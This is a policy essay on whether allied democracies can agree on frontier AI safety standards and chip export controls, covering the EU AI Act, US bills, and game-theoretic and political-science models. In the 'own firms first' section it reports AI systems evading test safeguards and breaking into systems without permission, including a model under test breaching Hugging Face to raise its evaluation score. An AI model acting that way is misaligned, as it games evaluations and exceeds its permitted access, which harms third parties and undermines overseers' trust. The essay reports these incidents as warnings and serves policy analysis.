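# Can Allied Democracies Agree on Frontier AI Safety Standards? The Transatlantic Record on Privacy, Antitrust, Subsidies and Export Controls

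## What a common front on frontier AI would have to cover

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the companies that build them. Governments worried about what these models can do, or about who ends up controlling them, can act in two ways. Own-firm rules place duties such as testing, reporting and risk management on AI companies in a government's own or an ally's jurisdiction. Rival-directed measures are meant to limit what a rival state, above all China, can obtain or build.

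The EU AI Act is an example of an own-firm rule. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand access to a company's model, order changes to it and fine the company, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Most of the companies it will deal with are American, which is why the definition includes an ally's firms. The US export controls on advanced AI chips are an example of a rival-directed measure. In the first week of December 2026, members of both parties in Congress questioned Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, about chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

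A government can impose both testing duties and export controls, and most do some of each. Acting together is harder for allies because the costs fall in different places. Testing duties cost developers time and money, while export controls reduce sales for companies that make chips and chip-making machines. A common front is a group of allied governments that apply compatible rules and, harder still, keep applying them when their own companies lose money as a result.

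### Who the allies are and what each has at stake

The allies here are the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Most of the leading developers are American. The research group Epoch AI counted twelve developers that had probably trained a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the threshold above which EU law imposes its strictest duties on AI models. Seven were American and one was European. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) cites this count. Nagrath writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that wants the EU to simplify its law.

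Europe is a large market for American AI companies. By Nagrath's figures, American chatbots take more than 95 percent of European chatbot traffic, so a European rule about models in practice mostly regulates American companies. Europe also has ASML, the Dutch company whose extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines print the most advanced chips. When Washington wants tighter controls on China, ASML loses sales and complains to the Dutch government. Japan is in a similar position, since its companies make much of the other equipment and many of the materials that chip factories need. Britain and Canada have neither a market of Europe's size nor a supplier like ASML. Their main assets are researchers and, in Britain's case, a government laboratory that tests frontier models.

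European governments worry about their dependence on American companies. The Commission's Technological Sovereignty Package of June 2026 would sort cloud and AI providers into four levels and leave American firms free to compete only in the lower two, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *How Wide is the Atlantic?* (2026). Europe wants American companies to be safer and also wants to rely on them less, but a common standard helps only with safety.

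China complicates both kinds of measure. The best open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, are Chinese. A regulator can fine the developer of such a model but cannot recall the copies, and an export control on chips does not restrict a file that is already public. Nagrath puts the Chinese share of European chatbot traffic at 0.03 percent. This probably understates Chinese reach, because web traffic does not include companies running downloaded models on their own servers. She also cites a German survey of companies that use AI, in which 2 percent relied on DeepSeek and 1 percent on Alibaba's Qwen, against more than 76 percent on American models. On that evidence, Chinese models are still marginal in Europe, though less so than the traffic figure suggests.

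### The European rules

The EU AI Act has been in force since August 2024, and no other ally has a comparable law that applies across its whole territory. It covers any provider in the world whose models reach users in the EU. Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, publish a summary of its training data, keep a policy for complying with EU copyright law and give information to the companies that build products on the model. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must also test it, including with deliberate attacks, assess and reduce the large-scale risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. A voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 gives companies one way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and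 Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Providers had to comply with these duties from August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or issue fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It acts through the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three escalating powers. The Office can first request documents, and a provider that sends incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine. It can then evaluate the model itself. Finally, it can order the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

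The maximum fine for a model provider is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Nagrath's figure of 7 percent applies to a different part of the Act, the ban on practices such as social scoring, but her point about the base of the calculation still holds. Microsoft's revenue in fiscal 2025 was $281.7 billion, so a 3 percent fine could reach about $8.5 billion. That is roughly two thirds of the $13 billion a year the company projected for its entire AI business, and it would be enough to get a president's attention.

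In 2026 the EU also loosened the Act with a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and Parliament and the member states agreed on it on 7 May 2026 (Fazlioglu, *Rewriting the rules of AI*). It entered into force on 27 July. The main reason given in the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready, and neither were the national authorities.

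The omnibus's biggest change concerns "high-risk" systems, a category for uses such as hiring, education and policing. Duties on the uses that the Act lists now start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2028 for other high-risk systems. Companies must now support their staff's AI literacy rather than ensure it. The omnibus also makes the Act stricter by banning AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and by widening the AI Office's enforcement role.

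For frontier AI, the important fact is that the EU's omnibus did not delay the duties on general-purpose models, and the AI Office received its powers on the planned day. Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic*, which predates the final text, treated the omnibus and President Trump's campaign against state AI laws as parts of the same retreat. That interpretation fits the high-risk rules well enough, but not the rules for frontier developers, which the EU kept on schedule.

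### The American rules

The United States has no federal statute that sets safety duties for frontier developers. Since 2025 the Trump administration has prioritized winning the AI race against China and has treated much regulation as an obstacle. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces this shift through the AI Action Plan of July 2025, an executive order of December 2025 and legislative recommendations in March 2026. The December order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened the federal funding of states that keep them.

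During 2026 the administration moved some way toward oversight through agreements with the companies. A June order set up voluntary federal reviews of new models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 30 September Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, built around internal controls and independent audits. On 3 December the companies and the White House task force set dates for carrying out the commitment, which remains nonbinding. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and control standards and board reviews have dates in January, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

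Calling the American approach "voluntary" could mislead. Hashim and colleagues say a bill requiring government approval before release would in effect formalize what the administration already does. The June 2026 order that cut allies off from two American models is also evidence that Washington intervenes. The executive has a lot of power over frontier models, but there is little written law from which companies or allies could predict how it will use that power.

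A June 2026 proposal by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would have overridden state AI laws for three years. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By 4 December, three serious frontier bills were before Congress. All three would leave stronger state laws in place, create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

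| Bill | Sponsors | Who tests the models | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Trahan (D) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | Independent verification organisations | A developer needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, liability for harm to third parties, limits on how fast capabilities grow |

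Hashim and colleagues rate the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, and it is the only one with a Republican sponsor. Their main complaint is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months. This Congress also ends in early January 2027, and every bill that has not passed by then lapses. The sponsors will have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control, with a president who still opposed regulation as of September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

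The states have gone further than Washington. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois has passed SB 315, the first American law to require independent third-party safety audits. These laws also shape federal drafting. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the Great American AI Act, a federal draft of June 2026, largely matches the state laws in its duties on safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reporting.

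The state laws look similar to the EU's rules. Joseph Dunne of George Washington University, whose remarks the GW Regulatory Studies Center summarises, thinks that the EU Act and the main American risk-management framework now "rhyme more than they clash." He is right about what developers must document and report, but the penalties differ greatly. California's are a million dollars a violation, while the EU's could reach billions.

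### Britain, Canada and Japan

Britain regulates AI mainly through its existing regulators. A government white paper of March 2023 gave them five principles to apply in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a right to contest decisions. For frontier models the government relies on its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025. The institute tests models, often before release, with the companies' consent. In July 2024 the new Labour government promised legislation for the developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Britain therefore has as much testing skill as any ally but very little power to compel a company that refuses to cooperate.

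Canada came close to passing its AI and Data Act, but the bill died in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament. Japan passed an AI law in May 2025 that promotes the technology and asks companies to cooperate, but does not fine those that don't. Both countries have government AI safety institutes.

### Four levels of agreement

Allies can agree about frontier AI at four levels, and they give up more freedom at each.

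A common front would first need shared language. Governments can sign the same statement or adopt the same definitions through a declaration, such as the Paris Declaration of November 2026, without changing their laws. But existing definitions differ. The EU's heavier duties begin at 10²⁵ operations, while the threshold is 10²⁶ in both California's law and the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations therefore counts as a systemic risk under EU law but not as a frontier model under California's. Two governments could sign a pledge about "frontier AI" and mean different companies.

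Shared test methods go a step further. Governments run the same tests under the same conditions so that they can compare results, but each still decides how to respond. If the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both test whether a model would help a novice make a pathogen, they need to ask the same questions, put the same effort into getting around the model's refusals and have the same depth of access. Otherwise, their scores may differ only because their tests do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government testing institutes, works at this level.

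Mutual recognition means that one government accepts another's tests or approvals in place of its own. The AI Office might, for instance, accept an American evaluation of a model and skip its own. At this level a government gives up some control, and its own citizens bear the consequences if the foreign tester was careless. Mutual recognition also requires a foreign test or approval to accept. The MONITOR Act would create an official American approval. The audits under the Joint Commitment give Brussels a much weaker basis for recognition because no American law backs them, and the British institute issues no approvals.

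At the last level, each ally puts equivalent duties into law and penalizes companies that break them. Strict domestic law is not enough on its own. The EU and California both have binding rules for frontier developers today, but neither has made any commitment to the other.

Measures aimed at rivals fit on the same scale. Allies can issue a joint statement about China, agree on the technical thresholds above which a chip counts as sensitive, accept each other's export licences, or all commit to punishing companies that ship chips in violation of the controls.

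### When an agreement counts as having held

Signatures are poor evidence that a past agreement between allies held. One also has to ask whether the governments applied it and whether it survived the first time keeping it hurt a company, a budget or a group of voters that one of them had reason to protect.

Current AI rules are not agreements between allies, but they show how far apart adoption, application and the first costly test can be. The EU adopted its high-risk duties in 2024 and postponed them six days before most were due to start, so they do not yet apply. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2025. Their costly test will probably come when the EU first imposes a large fine on an American company and Washington threatens tariffs in reply. The Joint Commitment has signatures, and its first real deadline is 31 December 2026. Its test comes when an auditor tells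 one company to hold back a model that a competitor is about to match.

This way of judging has a weakness, because an agreement can go for years without a serious test either when nobody cares about its subject or when it works so well that nobody tries to break it, and the two cases look alike from outside. Both should be judged "untested" unless there is evidence that a government wanted to defect and decided against it. Partial survival needs its own verdict too. Governments often keep an agreement alive by exempting whichever industry was complaining, and such an agreement has held only for the industries it still covers.

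## Three positions on whom to regulate first and whether the allies can agree

Most people who write about frontier AI want some duties on developers and some limits on what China can buy. They disagree about which to settle first, and the order matters because a dispute over one can hinder talks on the other. A European fine on an American developer can make it harder to agree on export controls, as American pressure on a Dutch supplier can for testing.

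Supporters of "own firms first" want the allies to agree on safety rules for their own developers before anything else. Supporters of "rivals first" want joint action against China and light rules at home. People who "expect a split" think domestic interests will divide the allies on either subject, and that governments should plan for coalitions of only some allies.

### Own firms first

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) is the most official statement of this position. Leaders of twenty countries and the European Commission issued it that September on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland. The signatories include Friedrich Merz of Germany, Mark Carney of Canada and Ursula von der Leyen for the Commission, but also the leaders of Kazakhstan and Kenya, so the group extends beyond allied democracies.

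1. Accidents and misuse start with the developers. The leaders write that AI systems have got around the safeguards on their tests, exploited security flaws and broken into real systems without permission. They had recent cases in mind. A model under test had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in an effort to raise its score on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the incident forced his company to pause training.
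2. Most of the developers are in allied countries. Eight of the twelve in Epoch AI's count are American or European, so allied governments can regulate them without asking Beijing.
3. The public thinks alike on both sides of the Atlantic. Andreas Jungherr, a political scientist at the University of Bamberg, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries and found German and American opinion on AI broadly similar, as GW Regulatory Studies Center reports.
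4. Shared testing is cheap. Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argues that internationally coordinated safety rules would be "less burdensome to industry". Amodei runs Anthropic, which would have to comply with them.

If all this is right, common tests and shared incident reports should spread among the allies even while they quarrel about trade. Binding duties should then follow, because companies would rather meet one standard than five.

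The point about developers has the best support, and some of it comes from inside the companies. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers signed a statement in July asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. The sponsors of three American state laws agree, and *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) calls the recent incidents "a warning shot to us all".

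The survey is weaker evidence than it looks. Jungherr asked about AI in the military and in policing, and both publics tended to accept it, objecting mainly to weapons that kill without human control. He did not ask whether people would accept slower or more expensive AI in exchange for safety tests. He also thinks the gap that matters is between elites and everyone else. If he is right, similar public opinion won't produce an agreement, because elites do the negotiating.

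Running a test takes little effort compared with agreeing on what the result means. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) writes that somebody has to decide what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and that at present the companies largely do. She proposes a public list of these choices, so that regulators could see how each developer made them without dictating the answers. Governments that want comparable results would have to go further and negotiate the choices with one another.

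The most damaging reply is that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the call by 22 September, although 21 countries had, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Most frontier AI developers are American, and France is home to Mistral, Europe's best-known one, so the governments asking for tests are mostly buyers of frontier AI. The text lists testing among the things companies should do and says governments should "develop and coordinate common standards", but no government promises to pass a law.

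Absence need not mean opposition. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said in the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. But the Americans also have a substantive objection, which García Herrero (2026) describes in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*: a slowdown that binds only American companies would be "a unilateral handicap".

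### Rivals first

Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, told a Brussels conference on 5 June 2026 that "we're in an AI war with China," according to Dawn's *Envoy warns EU to side with US in 'AI war' with China* (2026). He was answering a question about the Commission's plan to rely less on foreign technology. Puzder made the political case for this position, and the economic case comes mostly from Nagrath, whose argument includes figures on European chatbot use and turnover-based fines.

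1. AI will decide which states are powerful. Amodei expects it to become "the dominant source of military and economic power for any nation". Puzder warned that Beijing, if it won, might use its technological edge to coerce Europe economically.
2. The American lead is small but the allies can still secure it. Anthropic, in a paper on AI leadership in 2028, estimates that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. They would have to stop evasion of chip controls and what it calls "distillation attacks", in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of someone else's.
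3. European rules fall mainly on American companies. The 2025 edition of Stanford's AI Index recorded 40 American foundation models and 3 European ones. Nagrath extends the point beyond chatbots: Danish, German and Dutch police use software from the American company Palantir, and 13 of the 20 main suppliers of health AI in one industry report have American headquarters.
4. The rules slow those companies down against China. Large fines take money from research, and the fear of fines discourages new products. Chinese developers sell little in Europe, so they can spend more on innovation and on winning customers in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia.
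5. Quarrels over the rules divide the allies. Puzder said he gets concerned "when Europe attempts to decouple from the United States" on technology.

Nagrath proposes that Europe simplify its rules and work more closely with Washington. Nagrath predicts that this would preserve the American lead and keep the alliance calm, and that strict enforcement would let Chinese companies gain in third countries while Washington and Brussels fought about fines.

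Nagrath shows convincingly that American companies are the ones exposed, but not how much they lose, because her figures use maximum fines, which are only upper limits, and omit compliance spending. Her complaint about worldwide turnover also applies to Alibaba, which develops Qwen as a sideline to one of the world's largest retail businesses.

Europeans usually answer that regulation is a minor cause of Europe's weakness in AI. The German Marshall Fund's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"*, written after three American state legislators toured Paris and Brussels in December 2025, blames fragmented capital markets, energy costs, a shortage of computing power and difficulty keeping talent. It adds that many provisions of the AI Act were not yet in force, and that American companies already cooperate with other EU enforcement, for example on letting users move their data. This is a decent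 explanation of why Europe has so few developers, but Nagrath claims that the rules hurt American developers. The "not yet in force" argument also stopped applying to frontier models in August 2026.

Prices offer a better answer. García Herrero reports that American models' share of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers switch between models, fell from around 70 percent in the autumn of 2025 to closer to 30 percent a year later. DeepSeek charged $0.14 for a million input tokens (the word fragments that models read) on its V4 Flash model, while OpenAI charged $5 on GPT-5.5, about 35 times as much. Most of that year had passed before Brussels could fine anyone under the AI Act. OpenRouter's users probably care about price more than most, and García Herrero notes that American companies still dominate the expensive end of the market. Still, Chinese developers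 gained this share through low prices, and a lighter AI Act would have done very little to prevent that.

A second weakness of "rivals first" is that it leaves out accidents. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, American worry shifted between 2021 and 2022 from misuse of advanced AI in general to China in particular, and the export controls of October 2022 followed. Chip controls may keep Beijing from obtaining a dangerous model, but they do nothing about a model that breaks out of its test environment at an American company.

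Washington also cannot carry out the programme alone. Ronan Murphy, writing in 2025 for CEPA, a Washington think tank, noted that Europe dominates parts of the AI supply chain, most notably lithography machines. American officials evidently recognise this. According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, they brought the Netherlands into the December 2025 talks on Pax Silica, a declaration on securing the supply chain for AI and chips. Anyone who puts rivals first therefore needs European goodwill, and cannot expect Europe to give up its rules for nothing.

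### Expect a split

In September 2026 Xi Jinping made his first state visit to Washington in eleven years. He and President Trump extended their trade truce by two months and set up an "incident line" for AI emergencies. The economist García Herrero concluded from the visit that "neither Washington nor Beijing intends to slow down" and that Europe is not part of the conversation. She and others who share her view argue as follows.

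1. Diplomats sign agreements, but courts, legislatures and industries decide whether anyone applies them.
2. Allied governments side with their own companies when it matters. At the Paris AI summit of February 2025 more than 60 parties signed a statement on inclusive AI, and the United States and Britain refused. Washington then issued a memorandum threatening tariffs over European digital taxes and fines, as Anda Bologa recounted in CEPA's online journal, while Brussels dropped its plan for a directive on AI liability.
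3. Europe depends on companies it does not control. Firms from outside the EU supply more than 80 percent of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, by the Commission's estimate in Dawn's report.
4. A government without capacity of its own has little to bargain with. "Rules without leverage are not governance," writes García Herrero. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament whom Bologa quotes, says Europe "must strategically decouple" from companies that Washington could turn against it.

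García Herrero predicts that the United States and China will manage AI incidents between themselves. The United States would lead a club of allies, and China would lead one for poorer countries, built around the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it launched in July 2026. The European Union would regulate products made elsewhere.

The practical advice is to build capacity now. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), which independent experts wrote between May and September, covers how Europe can gain economic strength and agency, protect its citizens from AI-enabled shocks and keep its public institutions working. In its AI strategy, the Dutch government says it wants to reduce strategic dependencies together with "European and like-minded partners" (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). The Dutch prime minister also signed the September call for testing, so the Netherlands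 seems to be preparing for a split while trying to prevent it.

But capacity takes a long time to build. Puzder said Europe was too far behind to "catch up on its own", and Jungherr, who has no reason to favor Washington, also doubted that the turn toward sovereignty would work, since Europe's economy and security depend on American technology. Preparing for a split can also help cause one, because American companies that lose access to European public contracts have less reason to lobby for good relations. Joseph Dunne, who spoke at the same conference as Jungherr, takes a milder view of the Commission's package, seeing it as a way to gain time while still inviting American partners in.

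European leaders have not given up on the alliance either, though their overtures could be read as mere diplomacy. On 17 June 2026, just after American authorities forced Anthropic to block access to its latest models, von der Leyen told the G7 that the United States and EU "need to be strong partners in AI", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*. In September she called for international collaboration on testing and invited the frontier developers to talks, The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026) reported.

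Pessimists have trouble explaining why allies carry out some agreements, even though the theory they rely on most was written to explain a successful one.

### Putnam on promises that governments cannot keep

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, started from the Bonn summit of 1978. The big economies were deadlocked. Everyone wanted Germany and Japan to spend more and the United States to import less oil, but each government faced strong opposition at home. At Bonn, Germany promised extra spending worth 1 percent of national output, Japan promised to aim for 7 percent growth, and President Carter promised to free domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. The three governments kept virtually all of these promises. Putnam found that a powerful minority inside each government had wanted the promised policy all along but had been losing the domestic argument until the summit allowed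 it to prevail.

Putnam's model puts each leader at two tables. Negotiators reach a tentative deal at the international table, Level I. The deal then needs ratification at the domestic table, Level II. Putnam defines ratification as any decision required to endorse or implement the deal, such as a Senate vote or a trade union's cooperation. Domestic actors can only accept or reject the deal, because any amendment reopens the talks. A country's "win-set" is the set of all Level I deals that would be ratified at its Level II. A deal is possible only if the win-sets overlap.

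Suppose one could measure the strictness of a frontier AI standard from 0 to 10. Congress would ratify anything up to 6, and the European Parliament anything from 3 upward. The two governments can then agree on anything between 3 and 6. If Congress turns more hostile and will only go up to 4, the room shrinks to between 3 and 4, and at 2 it disappears. (These numbers are made up, and a real standard has more than one dimension.)

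A shrinking win-set can strengthen a government's bargaining position. When the limit falls from 6 to 4, American negotiators can truthfully say that nothing stricter will pass, and the final deal moves their way. Carter used this argument in the canal negotiations, warning Panama that further concessions would endanger ratification in the Senate. But a government that pushes this tactic too far risks ending up with no deal.

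Putnam also distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government breaks a promise because it benefits from doing so, from involuntary defection, in which it wants to keep the promise but can't because ratification fails. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, for example, American negotiators promised to abolish a customs rule known as the American Selling Price, but Congress refused. Similarly, the Japanese prime minister Eisaku Sato could not deliver the limits on textiles that he had promised President Nixon. Threats and concern for reputation work against voluntary defection, but they do little when a government can't get its promise ratified.

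For frontier AI, the risk of involuntary defection looks high on the American side. A president can sign a testing agreement on his own authority, but his successor can drop it, Congress can decline to fund it, and a company can sue. People who expect a split stop at this risk, but the Bonn deal suggests also looking for domestic factions that already want what the foreign governments are asking for. In the United States they include the state legislators, the 1,200 employees and the sponsors of the bills in Congress. In Brussels, many officials support simplifying the EU's rules anyway. An AI deal on the Bonn pattern would have Washington adopt binding tests and Brussels cut paperwork, and the minority in each capital would blame the other capital for the result.

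### Drezner and Bradford on large markets

Daniel Drezner, also a political scientist, puts less weight on ratification and more on market size. He argues in *All Politics Is Global* that governments with large internal markets, which in 2007 meant the United States and the European Union, write the world's regulations. In a summary of the book for Cato Unbound (2007), he calls agreement among the great powers "a necessary and sufficient condition" for effective global rules. Whether they agree depends on adjustment costs, meaning the cost to each side of changing its existing rules.

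Two of his cases are at opposite ends of the range. After the financial crises of the 1990s, Washington and Brussels both wanted stricter financial standards, and they secured them through small clubs of rich countries, even though their own banks were unenthusiastic. On genetically modified crops, their starting points differed, and farmers, biotechnology companies and consumer groups could not easily leave the market. Each side promoted its own standard abroad, neither persuaded the other, and other countries split between the two standards.

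Drezner expects coordination to be hardest in mature sectors whose people and capital cannot move, because those sectors put their energy into politics. Frontier AI is a young industry, which ought to help. But adjustment costs rise as companies build compliance departments and regulators hire staff around the existing rules, so agreement is easiest early. This is the best theoretical argument I know for "own firms first". Its weakness is that China's market is now large enough to make China a great power in Drezner's sense, so an agreement between Washington and Brussels alone would no longer be sufficient.

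Ann Florini, replying in Cato Unbound (2007), thought he badly overstated his case by treating companies, civil society and smaller states as having no real effect. Her view partly holds for AI, where developers write many of the tests and the Netherlands, a country of 18 million people, can delay the world's most advanced chip production.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, goes further than Drezner in one respect, arguing in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that the EU can set standards for the world without anyone's agreement. To do this, it needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, the political will to make them strict, and a target that cannot move away, such as consumers. Companies must also find it cheaper to make one version of a product for everybody than to make a special one for Europe.

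Bradford's mechanism applies only in part to frontier models. A developer trains a model once, at enormous cost, so it can reuse the documentation and safety tests it produces for Brussels in every other country. But it can also switch a model off country by country or keep a new one out of Europe altogether. If the mechanism works here, it will therefore spread testing and paperwork but leave decisions about release national. Jungherr is more dismissive and joked that the Brussels effect was always "fan fiction". Dunne recalled that the EU conceived the AI Act as a repeat of the Brussels effect and doubted that the influence would follow this time.

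### Farrell and Newman on dependence as a weapon

Supporters of "rivals first" usually assume that the United States and its allies can deny China what it needs. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, two political scientists, argue that a government can do this when it has legal power over one of the few hubs that global networks for payments, data and chips run through. It can then watch what passes through the hub or cut others off, which they call weaponized interdependence. For example, a handful of companies in allied countries design the chips and build the machines that make them, so their governments can use export controls to cut off supply.

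The same theory explains why Europeans worry about Washington. Their cloud services and AI models run through American hubs, and the Commission's officials fear a "kill switch". But Jungherr added that coercion through dependence undermines itself, because the target starts looking for other suppliers. Bologa made the same point about China in 2025, writing that the chip controls were pushing it to speed up its own production.

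A government can therefore use a hub only a limited number of times, so it matters what for. If Washington uses its hold over European AI to win arguments about fines, it speeds up the decoupling that Puzder complains about and weakens the coalition it needs for controls on China. Jungherr recommends managed interdependence, arguing that the Americans rely on European talent as much as Europe relies on American infrastructure.

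### A game between two governments

To illustrate the argument over what to do first, suppose two allied governments each decide whether to enforce a common safety standard on their companies or exempt them. If both enforce it, each gets a payoff of 3. If both exempt their companies, each gets 2, because the risk is higher for everyone. If only one does, it gets 4 because its companies win customers, and the other gets 1.

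The table gives one government's payoff under three sets of conditions. The other government faces the same numbers.

| Conditions | Other holds, this one holds | Other holds, this one exempts | Other exempts, this one holds | Other exempts, this one exempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Penalty of 2 on a lone exempter | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Same penalty, and holding costs 1.5 against a rival | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 | 2 |

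Without a penalty, each government does better by exempting, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other doesn't exempt and 2 instead of 1 if the other does. Both therefore exempt and get 2, although both would have preferred 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios used the same term for the AI companies' position, since each might slow down if it could trust the others to.

Suppose a government that exempts alone loses 2 through restricted access to the other's market. Its payoff falls from 4 to 2, which is less than the 3 it gets by holding, so once both governments hold, neither wants to leave. Any penalty above 1 would have this effect. But the penalty alone doesn't bring about an agreement if both governments start out exempting, because the first to hold would get 1 instead of 2. Governments therefore need summits and treaties to organize a simultaneous start.

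If a government that holds its companies to the standard loses ground worth r to China, holding together yields 3 − r, while exempting its own companies alone still yields 4 − 2 = 2 after the penalty. Holding together is therefore stable only when r is below 1. In the table r is 1.5, so a government does better by leaving. More generally, with a penalty p, holding together is stable when p is larger than 1 + r.

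A larger penalty can stop an ally from cheating, but it cannot make the agreement worth having once the rival gains more than the standard is worth. With p = 3 and r = 1.5, each government gets 1.5 by keeping the standard and 1 if it alone grants exemptions, so neither leaves. But both would get 2 if they scrapped the standard together.

Governments that care enough about the future can keep the agreement without a penalty. Robert Axelrod and others have shown that players who expect to meet again have less reason to cheat, a point Putnam emphasizes. Suppose the governments play every year, one exemption ends the agreement for good, and each values next year at a fraction w of this year. Holding to the agreement forever is worth (3 − r)/(1 − w). Cheating is worth 4 once and 2 in every later year, or 4 + 2w/(1 − w) in total. Holding is at least as good when w is at least (1 + r)/2. Without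 a rival, a government must value next year at least half as much as this year. With r = 0.5 it needs three quarters, and above r = 1 no amount of patience is enough. A government that expects to lose the next election, or thinks the AI race will be over in two years, has a low w.

Much of the dispute is about the size of r. Nagrath must think it is large. The OpenRouter prices suggest that safety rules cause only a small part of it, but nobody has measured it. Measures aimed at rivals also lower r, so export controls can make a safety standard easier to keep, and the two kinds of measures need not compete. Amodei's June 2026 proposal combines them. He wants mandatory third-party tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the others. The government could block a model that fails. He also wants a coalition of democracies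 that shares chips among its members, denies them to outsiders, and makes membership "as attractive as possible". In the game, the coalition raises the penalty for staying out and lowers the loss to China. The proposal would also suit Anthropic, an established developer that competes with cheaper Chinese models.

The game makes agreement look easier than it is in two ways. First, it treats the governments as equal, but most of the large developers are American, so Washington gains more by exempting its companies. If Washington's payoff from exempting alone were 6, the penalty would have to exceed 3 even with no rival. Second, the game imposes the penalty automatically. In practice the Commission would have to restrict an American model and then face tariffs under Section 301, the US law that allows retaliation against foreign practices Washington finds unfair. If the tariffs cost Europe more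 than it gains from enforcement, American companies will not believe the threat.

### The questions that divide the positions

The positions make different predictions about things the allies have already tried, and four questions separate them.

European judges have struck down two deals on sending personal data to the United States. If they did so because privacy is a fundamental right in EU law, a testing agreement may survive a court challenge. But if they did so because an American president had promised more than American statutes guarantee, a testing agreement that depends on executive orders has the same defect, and the pessimists' argument applies beyond privacy.

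Nagrath and Puzder's argument depends most on enforcement against foreign companies. It requires disputes over enforcement to spread, so that a fine on Google or Meta ends up damaging cooperation on trade and security. European officials say they apply their rules evenly to all companies, wherever they are from. American politicians have suspected otherwise, including Jim Jordan, who complained to Brussels in 2025 as chair of the House Judiciary Committee. The argument should be judged by whether past disputes stayed in their own field and how much either side gave up to end them.

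Governments on both sides of the Atlantic now want AI companies of their own, and a government that subsidizes a company has a reason to regulate it leniently. Supporters of "own firms first" need common rules to prevail over industrial policy most of the time when the two conflict. For those who expect the allies to split, industrial policy prevailing would be the simplest explanation of the rest of the transatlantic record.

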